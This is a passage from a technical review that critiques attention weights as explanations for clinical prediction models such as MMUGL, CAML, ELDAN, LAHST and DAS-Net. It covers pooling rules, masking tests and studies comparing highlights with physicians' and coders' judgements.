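| C: heart and circulation | C07AB (beta blockers) |
| G: urinary and reproductive system | G04CA (alpha blockers for the prostate) |
| N: nervous system | N05CD (benzodiazepine sedatives) |

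Each code's score comes from the CLS token's attention to it. Burger and colleagues score a category by pooling the scores of its codes, for example by taking the 90th percentile. They score a report by pooling the scores of all the concepts found in it, and pool again to compare types of report, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries. They also list the ten highest-scoring concepts from the two highest-ranked reports.

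For this patient, respiratory disease scores highly among the disease categories. The top reports are a radiology report, where tracheomalacia scores highly, and a discharge summary, where carinal reconstruction (rebuilding the point where the windpipe divides) scores highly. The researchers conclude that the scores are consistent across data types, and that the shared concept vectors promote this consistency and can make the model easier to interpret.

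The agreement doesn't extend to the medications. None of the eight medication codes begins with R, ATC's group for the respiratory system. The mapping from drugs to codes may be part of the reason. ATC gives some steroids one code for use in the gut and another for use in the lungs. Budesonide, for example, falls under both A07EA and R03BA. A patient with chronic airway obstruction could well have taken the steroid for the lungs, in which case the display would show a respiratory drug as a digestive one.

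The agreement between the disease codes and the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. Code 519.1 covers diseases of the windpipe, including tracheomalacia, and the operation rebuilds part of the windpipe, so all three probably record the same problem. Hospital coders also choose the codes after reading the notes. MMUGL gives related concepts similar vectors and passes them through the same transformer, so it will tend to give them similar relevance values. The scores could agree for these reasons even if the respiratory concepts had no effect on a prediction.

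### Four pooling rules and four rankings

Take an invented patient with nine disease codes whose attention weights sum to one. The table pools them in four ways.

| Category | Weights | Sum | Mean | Maximum | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory (R) | 0.30, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.090 | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Circulatory (C) | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.095 | 0.12 | 0.117 |
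| Endocrine (E) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0.26 | 0.260 |
| Order | | C, R, E | E, C, R | R, E, C | E, R, C |

Every column uses the same patient, model and weights, but each category ranks first under at least one rule and last under at least one other.

The sum is the share of attention a category receives. It is the easiest of the four to interpret, but it favours categories with many codes. Circulatory disease comes first here because four moderate weights add up. If a hospital recorded heart disease in more detail than lung disease, its patients' circulatory scores would tend to be higher for the same reason.

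The mean has the opposite bias, because every minor code lowers a category's average. Respiratory disease comes last only because the patient has three unimportant lung codes as well as the important one. Endocrine disease has a single code, so no minor codes lower its average.

The maximum uses only the highest-weighted code in each category, so three circulatory codes with weights of 0.10 to 0.12 count for no more than the highest-weighted one alone.

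How much a category's highest score counts towards its 90th percentile depends on the number of codes in the category. With linear interpolation, the usual default in statistical software, the calculation sorts the category's $n$ scores from lowest to highest and numbers them from 0. The percentile is a weighted average of the two scores on either side of position $0.9(n-1)$. For the four respiratory codes the position is 2.7, which gives 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.216. For up to ten codes, the highest score has a weight of $1.1 - 0.1n$ and the next highest has the remainder. With eleven or more codes, the highest score doesn't count.

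Under this rule, 90 percent of the real patient's respiratory score comes from whichever of the two respiratory codes has more attention. Of the three circulatory codes, the one with the least attention does not affect the circulatory score.

If Burger and colleagues also pool reports by the 90th percentile, a discharge summary with 200 concepts would get roughly the score of its 21st-highest concept. In any report with more than 100 concepts, the ten highest-scoring concepts would not affect the report's rank, even though a reader sees them as the reason to look at the report.

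A developer also has to decide how broad to make the categories. ATC has 14 main groups and 90 therapeutic subgroups, according to *SMI* (2026), which represents medical codes by their place in such hierarchies. The patient's eight medication codes fall into five main groups, and three of those codes are in the digestive group. Grouping by therapeutic subgroup (A02, A06 and so on) puts each code in its own category, so pooling changes nothing. Standard categories can also separate related codes. For example, V45.82 records an operation to widen a coronary artery, but it belongs to a supplementary chapter, so it adds nothing to the circulatory score.

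### Heads, list lengths and repeated concepts

Before pooling by category, a developer has to select or combine the CLS token's weights from different heads and layers. Burger and colleagues tried encoders with one, two or four heads and one or two layers, so there may be up to eight sets of weights, and they don't say how they combine them. Suppose one code has weights of 0.60 and 0.02 in two heads, and another has 0.35 in both. Averaging the heads ranks the second code higher, 0.35 to 0.31, while taking each code's higher weight ranks the first code higher. *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation* (2020) includes a table of the three visits that another of the patient's visits attends to most. The caption specifies that the weights come from the first head of the first layer, but gives no reason for that choice.

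Scores for different types of data are not comparable either. Each list has its own softmax, and the layers after the encoder determine how much the medications affect the prediction relative to the diseases. Even if the medication summary had no effect on the prediction, the scores of the medication codes would still sum to 1. A medication category with a score of 0.4 may therefore affect the prediction less than a disease category with a score of 0.2.

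List length also changes the scores. If one concept has a relevance value of 2 and every other concept has 0, its attention weight is 0.60 in a list of six, 0.16 in a list of 39 and 0.02 in a list of 300. Lists of report concepts can easily be that long. In *TAPER* (2019), another model trained on MIMIC-III, the average visit has 20.5 codes and 7,898 words of notes. In the chart of the example patient's top report concepts, the scale runs to only about 0.02, while the average weight for six disease codes is about 0.17. The report concepts' much lower weights may be entirely due to the number of concepts that share the attention.

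Another problem with the ranking of reports is that MMUGL merges the concepts from all of a visit's reports into one set. A concept that appears in five reports enters the encoder once and gets one weight, which the display then counts towards all five reports. The model has no information about which report a concept came from and, unlike some other models, never computes a weight for a report. Deleting the top-ranked report might leave the prediction unchanged if the other reports mention the same concepts. A discharge summary is especially likely to share its high-scoring concepts with other reports because it covers the whole stay.

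The display labels each report concept with its UMLS code and the start of its description. Unless it also shows the negation flag, a high score beside "pneumonia" could come from a sentence that rules pneumonia out.

All these scores describe only the step that summarises one visit. The encoder processes each visit separately, so a code's score is the same whatever happened at the patient's other visits. How much the visit affects the prediction depends on the RNN and the second attention step, which the scores leave out. When the model predicts many diagnoses at once, all the diagnoses share a single set of scores, as in Dipole. Burger and colleagues don't name the task behind the example patient's display, so it is unclear which prediction the rankings are supposed to explain.

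### A training loss that spreads attention out

Some diseases and medications are far more common than others, and Burger and colleagues wanted to stop the attention from concentrating on the most common ones. They therefore added a term to the pretraining loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{recon} + \lambda L_{sum}$$

$L_{recon}$ measures how badly the model reconstructs the visit's codes from the CLS summaries. $L_{sum}$ measures the same error when the model ignores the CLS token and reconstructs a list of codes from the unweighted sum of their output vectors. Every code contributes equally to this sum, so the model can't do well by attending to only a few. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much $L_{sum}$ counts, and its final value was 0.25.

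The researchers measured the entropy of the CLS token's attention weights, $H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, which is low when a few inputs have most of the weight and high when the weights are even. For four codes with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.59, and for four equal weights it is 1.39. As they raised $\lambda$, entropy rose and the model reconstructed the codes better. They suggest that the model could miss rare diseases if its attention is sharply concentrated.

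The added term also helped the model pretrained to reconstruct only diseases. Its AUC for heart failure rose from 0.869 to 0.876, and its F1 score for predicting the next visit's diagnoses rose from 0.244 to 0.254. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) With ordinary pretraining, the gain in predicting diagnoses was negligible.

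How widely the attention scores are spread depends partly on a training setting, $\lambda$. Two versions of MMUGL with different values of $\lambda$ could make similar predictions for a patient, yet one might put most of the attention on two codes and the other divide it among ten. A clinician might think the concentrated scores show a clear reason for the prediction, but the spread of the scores is poor evidence of how many codes drove it.

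Spreading the attention more evenly also affects the pooled rankings. If all the weights were equal, ranking by sum would order the categories by their number of codes, and ranking by mean, maximum or 90th percentile would leave them tied. As the weights get closer to equal, the ranking by sum depends more on the number of codes, and the other rankings depend more on small differences in weight.

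### What the masking experiments tested

Burger and colleagues examined the attention scores across the whole dataset as well as for one patient. They took the eight highest-scoring report concepts, grouped them by type of report, and compared their distribution with that of all report concepts. After pretraining, concepts from discharge summaries made up a much larger share of the top-scoring concepts than of all report concepts. This makes sense because the model was learning to reconstruct the visit's codes, and a discharge summary covers the whole visit.

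The share of "respiratory" reports fell by more than a factor of ten. These are mostly standard forms for recording a patient's breathing, and their field names produce the same concepts for patient after patient. Concepts that hardly vary can't help a model tell patients apart, so the low attention is reasonable. Fine-tuning for diagnosis in general raised the share again, while fine-tuning for heart failure lowered it further. The weights evidently depend on what the model has to predict, but this comparison doesn't test whether the top concepts for a given patient affected the output.

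An experiment on missing data comes closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers replaced a growing share of the input concepts with a mask token, either at random or in order of attention score, and measured how well the model could still reconstruct the visit's codes. Performance fell faster overall when they used attention scores to choose what to mask. The experiment follows the same logic as comprehensiveness and avoids one weakness of many removal tests, because the model was trained with the mask token throughout pretraining and had learned to handle records with gaps.

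The result supports only the claim that attention picks out concepts that matter for reconstructing a visit better than chance does. It doesn't cover heart failure or any other clinical prediction, and it compares attention only with random order, not with another explanation method such as gradients. Burger and colleagues also didn't mask a whole category or report to see whether the highest-ranked one mattered most, so the rankings that a clinician would see remain untested.

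Masking all the report concepts at once in a trained heart failure model lowered F1 only from 0.751 to 0.733 over 1,221 test patients. For the 796 patients with no recorded history of heart failure, who are harder to predict, F1 fell from 0.477 to 0.440. The reports therefore added a little information overall, and somewhat more when the codes contained no direct sign of heart failure. The attention scores could not have shown this, because the report concepts have their own list, and the scores in it add up to the same total for every patient.

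### DAS-Net's weights for each type of data

A model can make its scores comparable across types of data by learning a weight for each type. Trottet, Allam and colleagues (2024) do this in *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* with DAS-Net, which predicts how active a patient's arthritis will be at a later visit. They used a Swiss registry with 10,589 patients after cleaning. The model receives clinical measurements, medications, patients' reports of their symptoms, and demographic details such as age and sex.

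The clinical measurements, medications and symptom reports are sequences of events, and a separate RNN processes each sequence. Local attention then combines the RNN's outputs $L(e_i)$ for the events $e_i$ of one type:

$$H = \sum_i a^{loc}_i\,L(e_i)$$

Global attention combines the results for the three types with the vector for the demographic details:

$$P = \sum_{\text{types}} a^{glob}_{type}\,H_{type} + a^{glob}_{dem}\,e_{dem}$$

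The local weights sum to one within a type, and the global weights sum to one across all four types. Multiplying them gives an overall weight for each event. If the clinical measurements have a global weight of 0.6 and the latest visit has a local weight of 0.5, that visit has an overall weight of 0.30. A reader can compare this with the weight of a prescription, which isn't possible with MMUGL's scores.

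At a patient's first prediction, clinical measurements had about two thirds of the global weight. Their share grew as the record got longer, and among the measurements, those from the latest visit had the most local weight. Trottet and colleagues consider this reasonable because the measurements include earlier disease activity scores, which predict later ones well. When a patient was about to improve by at least 20 percent, the model gave less weight to clinical measurements and more to the other types of data.

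Like Dipole's weights, these weights do not measure contributions to the prediction, even with a common total, because the RNN's outputs mix information from several visits and a nonlinear network follows the weighted sum. The global weights sum to one, so when the share for clinical measurements grows, the other shares fall, even if medications affect the prediction as much as before.

Trottet and colleagues point out that their explanations agree with one another and with clinical knowledge. Agreement with clinical knowledge is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it doesn't show that they describe how DAS-Net makes its predictions. Agreement with SHAP doesn't show this either, because the researchers computed SHAP values for a simpler network that receives only the latest value of each measurement. Past disease activity was the strongest predictor in both analyses, which is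 better evidence about arthritis than about DAS-Net's weights. XGBoost, a tree-based method like LightGBM, also received only the latest values, and its mean squared error for one of the two activity scores was 0.992, against 0.965 for DAS-Net. The older history evidently adds little to accuracy. That fits the high weight on recent visits, but it doesn't show how much DAS-Net relies on them. To find out, the researchers would have to remove parts of the record and run DAS-Net again, and the paper's main text reports no such test.

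### Checking the weights by masking a source

Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) run a test of this kind in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*. Their model uses hourly measurements, notes and chest X-rays from intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV to predict death and 25 conditions. They left out discharge summaries, which state the conditions the model has to predict.

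The model has ten routes from the data to a prediction: one for each source, six for ordered pairs of sources, and one for all three together. The pairs are ordered because each one uses attention to update one source with information from another. "X-rays updated with notes" is therefore a different route from "notes updated with X-rays". For patient $p$ and condition $c$, the model combines the routes' vectors $e_r$ as

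$$d_{p,c} = \sum_r R_{p,r,c}\,\alpha_{p,r}\,e_r$$

The activation $\alpha_{p,r}$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly route $r$ is expressed for patient $p$ and is the same for every condition. The coefficients $R_{p,r,c}$ depend on the condition $c$ and sum to one over the routes. A route's weight is its activation multiplied by its coefficient, so the same patient can have high weights on X-rays for pneumonia and low ones for diabetes.

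Hooman and colleagues test the model without a source by disabling every route that uses it, rescaling the remaining coefficients and running the model again without retraining. The table compares some of the largest weights with the resulting F1 scores, averaged over the conditions in each group.

| Group | Some of the largest weights | F1, all sources | F1, no X-rays | F1, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
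| Cerebrovascular (1 condition) | X-rays updated with notes, 40% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Respiratory (6) | Notes updated with X-rays, 16%; X-rays alone, 9–17% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular (8) | All three together, 15–17%; notes alone, 12–14% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Metabolic (4) | Measurements alone, 22% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For respiratory conditions, the weights and the test broadly agree, since X-rays have substantial weight and removing them worsens the predictions. They disagree for acute cerebrovascular disease, mainly stroke. Removing the X-rays eliminates the route with 40 percent of the weight but hardly changes F1, while removing the notes ruins the prediction. Someone reading only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model needs the X-rays and the notes together.

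This can happen because of how the model builds a pair route. In "X-rays updated with notes", the attention step takes its values from the notes and adds them to the X-ray vectors. Most of the useful information in that route can therefore come from the notes, and the route's weight doesn't measure how much comes from each source.

Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, in which certain words in the notes happen to correlate with signals in the images. A simpler explanation is that the notes contain information about the stroke that a chest X-ray doesn't show. Apart from discharge summaries, the notes in MIMIC-IV are radiology reports, and for a stroke patient these would normally include the report on a brain scan. Relying on the notes would then be sensible, but the weight on a route named after X-rays would be misleading.

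The respiratory result is also hard to interpret because radiology reports often describe the same chest X-rays that the model receives as images. Removing either source may leave much of its information available in the other, so the drops from 0.40 to 0.31 and 0.33 could both understate how much the model uses what the X-rays show.

Group averages can hide large differences, as pooled attention scores can. Without notes, average F1 for the cardiovascular group falls by only 0.08, but F1 for conduction disorders (faults in the heart's electrical system) falls from 0.57 to 0.29. F1 for essential hypertension stays at 0.61.

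The test is also incomplete for the measurements. Hooman and colleagues always keep them when they test individual conditions, because intensive care units always record them. Their conclusion that metabolic conditions depend on measurements therefore rests on the weights and on the small effect of removing the other sources.

For predicting death, the AUC was 0.80 with all three sources, 0.70 without notes, and 0.76 without notes or X-rays. If the drop without notes reflected only lost information, removing the X-rays too should not have raised the AUC. The model probably combines measurements and X-rays poorly when notes are missing, because it trained only on patients who had all three sources. A drop in performance after masking a source can therefore overstate how much information it provides. The scores are also totals over many patients, so they can't confirm the weights that Hooman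 and colleagues display for three individual patients.

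## Ranking notes and passages for each predicted code, and how readers judged them

MMUGL computes only one set of attention weights per visit, so a doctor sees the same top report whether asking why it predicted pneumonia or why it predicted diabetes. Other models compute separate weights over passages or documents for each code they predict. Most of them automate medical coding. They take the notes from a patient's stay or visit and predict the codes that professional coders assigned. The evidence for a code is often a few words in the notes, so people can check whether a highlighted passage supports it.

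### CAML's separate weights for each code

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, present a model called CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification). It receives the discharge summary of a MIMIC-III stay and gives a probability to each of 8,922 ICD-9 codes. The calculation has four steps:

1. A convolution slides a window of ten words along the text and computes a vector $h_n$ at each position $n$.
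2. Each code $\ell$ has its own learned vector $u_\ell$. The dot product of $u_\ell$ with $h_n$ is the relevance of position $n$ to that code, and a softmax over all positions gives the attention weights: $\alpha_\ell = \text{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell)$, where $H$ holds all the position vectors.
3. The weighted sum $v_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,h_n$ represents the summary for that code.
4. The output is $p_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell \cdot v_\ell + b_\ell)$, where $\beta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the code's own output weights and constant.

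All codes share the position vectors. Only $u_\ell$ differs in the second step, and it is enough to move the highlights. Take an invented summary with three passages. Their relevance values are 3, 0 and 2 for pneumonia, 0, 3 and 0 for diabetes, and zero throughout for a hip fracture:

| Passage | Weight for pneumonia | Weight for diabetes | Weight for hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation in the left lower lobe | 0.705 | 0.045 | 0.333 |
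| Metformin twice daily | 0.035 | 0.909 | 0.333 |
| Completed a course of antibiotics | 0.259 | 0.045 | 0.333 |

CAML computes 8,922 sets of attention weights for every summary, one for each code. Each set sums to one, including the set for hip fracture, which nothing in this record suggests. CAML gives nearly all of the codes a low probability, and a display has to leave out their weights, or it will show "evidence" for conditions that the model does not predict.

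Giving each code its own weights avoids shared rankings, but a high weight still doesn't mean that a passage raised the code's probability. The vector $u_\ell$ determines how much weight a position gets, and $\beta_\ell$ determines whether it pushes the probability up or down. As in RETAIN, no further layer follows the weighted sum, so a developer could compute a signed contribution for each position, $\alpha_{\ell,n}\,\beta_\ell \cdot h_n$, but Mullenbach and colleagues rank passages by $\alpha$ alone. A reader can see exactly which text each weight refers to, unlike with weights in the later layers of a transformer, because each $h_n$ depends on only ten words.

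Attention also made the model more accurate. CAML reached an F1 score of 0.539, compared with 0.419 for a convolutional network (CNN) that keeps the largest value of each coordinate instead of computing a weighted sum. About 71 percent of the eight codes that CAML scored highest for each summary were correct.

### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge passages chosen by four methods. For each of 100 predicted codes drawn at random from the test set, each method picked the most important run of four words. CAML chose the run with the highest average attention weight. The researchers then added five words on either side of each run to make a fourteen-word passage.

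Two of the rival methods explain other prediction models. The first explains a logistic regression on the words in the summary, and scores a run by summing its words' coefficients for the code. The second explains the CNN without attention, and scores a run highly if it supplied many of the largest values and the output weights on those values are high. The remaining method searches the summary for the four words most similar to the code's official description, without using a prediction model.

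The physician saw the code, its description and the four passages, but not which method produced each passage. He selected every passage that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN without attention | 36 | 13 |

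The first column seems to include the second, so the physician rejected more than half of CAML's passages. With 100 codes, each figure in the first column has a standard error of about five points, too large to distinguish the top three methods.

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism finds meaningful explanations. But the physician accepted about as many passages from the text search, which has no access to CAML's predictions and so can't explain how CAML made them. This makes the attention result weaker evidence about the model. The comparison somewhat favoured the search, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out every case in which no passage had any similarity to the description, about 12 percent of the pairs of notes and codes in the test set. If those cases counted as failures, the search would score about 42.

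A rejected passage is just as hard to interpret. For one patient with the code for systolic heart failure, CAML picked a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician didn't select. Logistic regression picked one about poor systolic function on a recent heart scan, which he rated highly informative. But valve disease and heart failure often occur together, so CAML may well have used the valve passage to predict the code. The physician's choice shows that the passage is poor evidence for heart failure, but it doesn't show whether the passage affected the prediction.

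Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce the evaluation and found that even the ranking of the methods changed. They obtained the physician's ratings, but the record of which method had produced which passage no longer existed. They therefore rebuilt or retrained the methods where necessary and assigned each passage to the method that now gave it the highest score. On the 99 summaries they could identify, CAML rose from 46 to 54, overtaking the text search, which stayed at 48. The CNN rose from 36 to 46, overtaking logistic regression, which went from 41 to 43.

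Wood-Doughty and colleagues then explained the predictions of a CAML variant using simple linear models, one per code, trained to imitate them. They had no physician to judge the passages, so they trained a classifier on the earlier physician's ratings to predict whether he would have accepted a passage, which it did correctly about 67 percent of the time. The classifier accepted 65 of 99 passages from the linear models and 48 from the variant's own attention. Once they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges overlapped (39 to 59 for the linear models and 34 to 52 for attention), so they claim only that the linear models' passages are at least as plausible as those from attention.

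### Weighting whole documents within an encounter

CAML receives a single discharge summary, but a coder may have to read several documents for one encounter, and outpatients rarely get a discharge summary. Shing, Wang and Resnik (2019), in *Assigning Medical Codes at the Encounter Level by Paying Attention to Documents*, built a model for this situation. They used data on 463,866 outpatient encounters from 3M Health Information Systems, a company that sells coding software. Of these encounters, 31 percent had one document and the rest had 3.9 on average. Coders had assigned codes for procedures such as cataract surgery to each encounter as a whole, so the training data didn't show which document justified which code.

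The model, ELDAN (Encounter-Level Document Attention Network), first turns the words and medical concepts in each document into a vector $d_j$. It then computes a weight for each document and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$u_j = \tanh(W d_j + b), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(u_j \cdot v)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k \cdot v)}, \qquad e = \sum_j a_j\,d_j$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the attention vector $v$. Another linear step and a softmax then turn $e$ into the probability of the code. Shing and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 150 most frequent codes, so each code has its own document weights.

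Unlike MMUGL, ELDAN keeps the documents separate until the weighted sum, so each weight belongs to one document. Weighting the documents differently also slightly raised the average F1 score over the 20 most frequent codes, from 58.0 percent for a version with equal weights to 60.4 percent.

To test the weights, Shing and colleagues had experienced coders review every document in 393 further encounters. For each code on an encounter, the coders marked every document with sufficient evidence for it. They didn't see or rate the model's weights. The researchers later compared the coders' choices with the weights, counting a document as selected by the model if its weight was more than half the largest weight in the encounter. For example, with weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the cut-off is 0.25, so the first two documents count as selected.

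A random choice will often be right when an encounter has only two or three documents, so Shing and colleagues applied the same rule to random weights 500 times. Across the 19 codes that occurred in the sample, the average F1 score was 88 percent for attention and 62 percent for random weights. Attention matched the coders perfectly on seven codes, but one of these codes had only two encounters, each with a single document, so any weights would have scored 100 percent on it.

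The samples were small, with 94 encounters across the 19 codes and no more than ten for any code. Attention also did worse than chance on one code, for removing dead tissue from wounds, with an F1 score of 58 percent compared with 65 percent. The coders had found evidence in 16 of the 23 documents for that code. The F1 score implies that attention selected 15 documents and that 9 of them were among the 16, a lower proportion than random selection would be expected to give.

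This is stronger evidence about the model than the physician's ratings of CAML's passages. A discharge summary may mention a condition in ten places, and a model can use one while the display highlights another. If only one document in an encounter describes the cataract operation, a network that detects the operation reliably has probably used that document. It could still have used an indirect sign in another document, such as a prescription for eye drops, and the coders' marks can't rule this out. Shing and colleagues expect the weights to help coders, but they didn't measure whether coders work faster or make fewer mistakes when they see them.

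### LAHST and the average over fifty codes

In *Continuous Predictive Modeling of Clinical Notes and ICD Codes*, Hernandez Caralt, Ng and Rei (2024) apply per-label attention to all the notes from a stay, in the order staff wrote them. Their model, LAHST (Label-Attentive Hierarchical Sequence Transformer), predicts the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III at any point in the stay from the notes available so far. It splits the notes into chunks of 512 tokens and turns each chunk into a vector with a pretrained language model. A transformer layer then mixes information from earlier chunks into later ones. Each code's own query vector then produces weights over the chunks, and the model computes the code's probability from the weighted sum.

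The AUC was 0.829 after two days in hospital and 0.946 on the last day, when the discharge summary is available. To find out which documents mattered at each stage, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all the codes for each type of document. After two days, diagnostic test reports had the highest weights, including those from radiology and echocardiography (ultrasound scans of the heart). On the last day, most of the attention moved to the discharge summary. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues consider this correct because test reports are meant to help with diagnosis and a discharge summary covers the entire stay.

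Their accuracy figures support the point about the discharge summary. Adding it to the other notes raised F1 from 53.5 to 70.3 percent. In a separate comparison on the last day, the model scored 71.0 percent with the latest 16 chunks and 71.1 percent with the whole record, so the earlier notes evidently add very little once the summary exists. For the first two days, the researchers didn't test whether removing the radiology or echocardiography reports made predictions worse.

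The averaging discards the main benefit of per-label attention. Suppose one code, heart failure, gives a patient's echocardiography report a weight of 0.90 and the other 49 codes give it 0.05 each. The average is 0.067, and a reader can't tell from it that the report dominates the weights for heart failure. Conversely, a report with a fairly high weight for most codes will have a high average even if its weight is close to zero for the code the reader cares about.

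In the version of this dataset that Mullenbach and colleagues used, a stay had 5.7 of the 50 codes on average. An average over all 50 sets of weights therefore mostly reflects codes that the patient didn't receive, such as the one for hip fracture in the invented summary.

The average weight for a type of document also doesn't reflect how many such documents there are. MIMIC-III has about 23 times as many nursing notes as echocardiography reports. If a nursing note had on average a tenth of the weight of an echocardiography report, nursing notes would still have more than twice the total weight.

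For a single patient and code, a developer could simply display that code's attention weights. The weights on the last day would need careful interpretation, because the transformer layer has already mixed earlier notes into the vectors for the discharge summary. A high weight on the summary can therefore partly reflect a scan from the first day.

### Comparing highlights with evidence that people marked

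A physician's ratings apply only to the passages the physician rated, so every new method needs new ratings. If people mark the evidence in a set of records once, researchers can score any number of methods against it. *MDACE* (2023) provides such a dataset for MIMIC-III, with the words that justified each code marked by professional coders. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) provides another for 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, with more than twice as many marked passages per summary as MDACE.

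Li and colleagues tested the attention weights of CAML and two later models with per-label attention, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They took the 200 tokens with the highest weights and measured their overlap with the marked evidence, counting a word as a match wherever it occurred in the summary. The F1 scores were 6.5 percent for CAML, 7.2 percent for LAAT and 8.8 percent for PLM-ICD. Google's language model Gemini 2-Flash scored 37.3 percent when the researchers asked it for the passages in the notes that supported a given code.

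The scores for attention understate how well it ranks the evidence. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, so if the rule selects 200 tokens for each code, even a ranking that put all the marked evidence first would score only about 12 percent. In a test on the 50 most common codes, Li and colleagues selected 50 tokens, which would raise that ceiling to roughly 42 percent. PLM-ICD scored about 12 percent in that test, so most of the gap below the ceiling comes from its ranking.

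Gemini's passages were the most plausible in the comparison, but it had no part in the other three models' predictions. Like the search for code descriptions, it finds evidence for a code rather than the reasons for a model's output. Li and colleagues also trained PLM-ICD to put its attention on Gemini's passages. Overlap with the human marks rose by about one point, and F1 for predicting codes barely changed (from 73.4 to 73.3 percent). Developers can thus train attention weights to look more plausible as a separate goal from predicting codes.

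*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement on MDACE. In roughly 80 percent of 586 test cases, the better of two models highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked. Matching one token is much easier than achieving a high F1 score, and exact matches were far less common. The result is also not for raw attention, because the study used AttInGrad, which multiplies each attention weight by a score based on gradients. Edin and Borgholt (2024) introduced that method in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. The better model had also trained on evidence marked by coders.

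The models' highlights often differed from the coders' marks for reasons other than model error. The coders had marked only as much evidence as they needed to justify a code, while the models tended to highlight every mention, such as "hypertension" in four places. About half of the highlights that shared no token with the coders' marks still had the same meaning as the marked words.

Other highlights were harder to classify. For high blood pressure, the models sometimes picked out "ACE", from ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that treat it. For depression, they picked out "anxiety". Beckh and colleagues ask whether the models are confused or correct here. Neither word would justify the code to an auditor, so both count against plausibility. But both could be faithful, since patients who take ACE inhibitors often have high blood pressure and anxiety often accompanies depression.

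### Marking the reasons for a death that hasn't happened yet

The notes usually contain a sentence that supports a given code. Death in hospital is a future outcome with no such sentence, so an annotator has to decide which facts make it more or less likely. Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) compared highlights with human judgement on this task in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*. Their models used notes and measurements from intensive care stays in MIMIC-III to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

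They explained the text with two methods instead of raw attention. One multiplies each attention weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. The other, ALTI, tracks how the layers of a transformer mix information between tokens. A final-year medical student marked the parts of the text that supported death or survival in 200 cases. Adding the text had raised the predicted risk in half of these cases and lowered it in the other half.

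The overlap was small, with F1 ranging from 0.075 to 0.166 depending on the model and the type of note. Ravichandran and colleagues give no separate figures for the two methods. The student usually marked a serious condition once, while the models' highlights covered several mentions of it. The student also marked some measured values that the highlights never included. Where a note ruled out bleeding with the words "no melena" (no black stools), the student marked both words, but the highlight covered only "melena". The highlights also included words with no obvious medical meaning, such as "patient".

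The researchers then masked the highlighted tokens. For a text-only model with an AUC of 0.80, masking the top 15 tokens lowered the AUC to 0.734, while masking 15 random tokens left it at 0.799. The model was therefore using information in the highlights, even though the student had marked little of it. So poor agreement with a human reader doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

Height and weight were often missing, and the researchers had filled the gaps with default values. Their medical expert said that neither measurement matters for predicting death, but when they trained a model without the two, its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.78. A faithful explanation of the original model might therefore have to include height and weight, even though a doctor would probably object. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that the model may use changes in weight as a sign of fluid balance. It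 could also have learned from whether a value was missing.

### Asking readers whether the highlights help

Another approach is to ask users what they think of a display. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) did this with five medical experts, who each classified 200 abstracts of biomedical articles by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The task did not involve patient records or assessing patients.

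The experts worked on Epistemonikos, a database that many physicians use to find medical research. For each abstract, the interface displayed the study type that a transformer had predicted and the predicted probability. Three of the four versions also displayed the attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer. One showed a higher weight with a darker background, one with darker text and one with a longer bar under the word. After each abstract, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how much the probability and the highlighted words had helped them.

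The average rating for the probability was above 4 for every type of article. The highlights did much worse:

| Type of article | Best-rated highlights | Rating | Rating for bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | Background colour | 2.58 | 1.75 |
| Broad syntheses | Background colour | 2.32 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trials | Text brightness | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trials | Background colour | 2.09 | 1.63 |

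Bars came last every time, although design theory favours them because people compare lengths more precisely than shades. All three formats showed the same kind of attention score, so the differences between them come from the display. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor test of the weights, because they partly measure the graphic design.

The experts also rated their workload. Average mental demand was lowest with background colour (37 out of 100, against 46 without highlights), while frustration was lowest without highlights (28, against 30 for background colour and 49 for bars). Only five experts took part and their answers varied widely, so these differences are suggestive at best.

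The low ratings may not apply to hospital records. The transformer's F1 score was 0.97, so the experts had little reason to look for its mistakes, and an abstract is short enough to check without highlights. Someone searching thousands of words of notes for one diagnosis might find highlights more useful. Carvallo and colleagues report the experts' opinions of the highlights, but not whether the highlights helped them classify abstracts faster or more accurately.

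### When a convincing passage is enough

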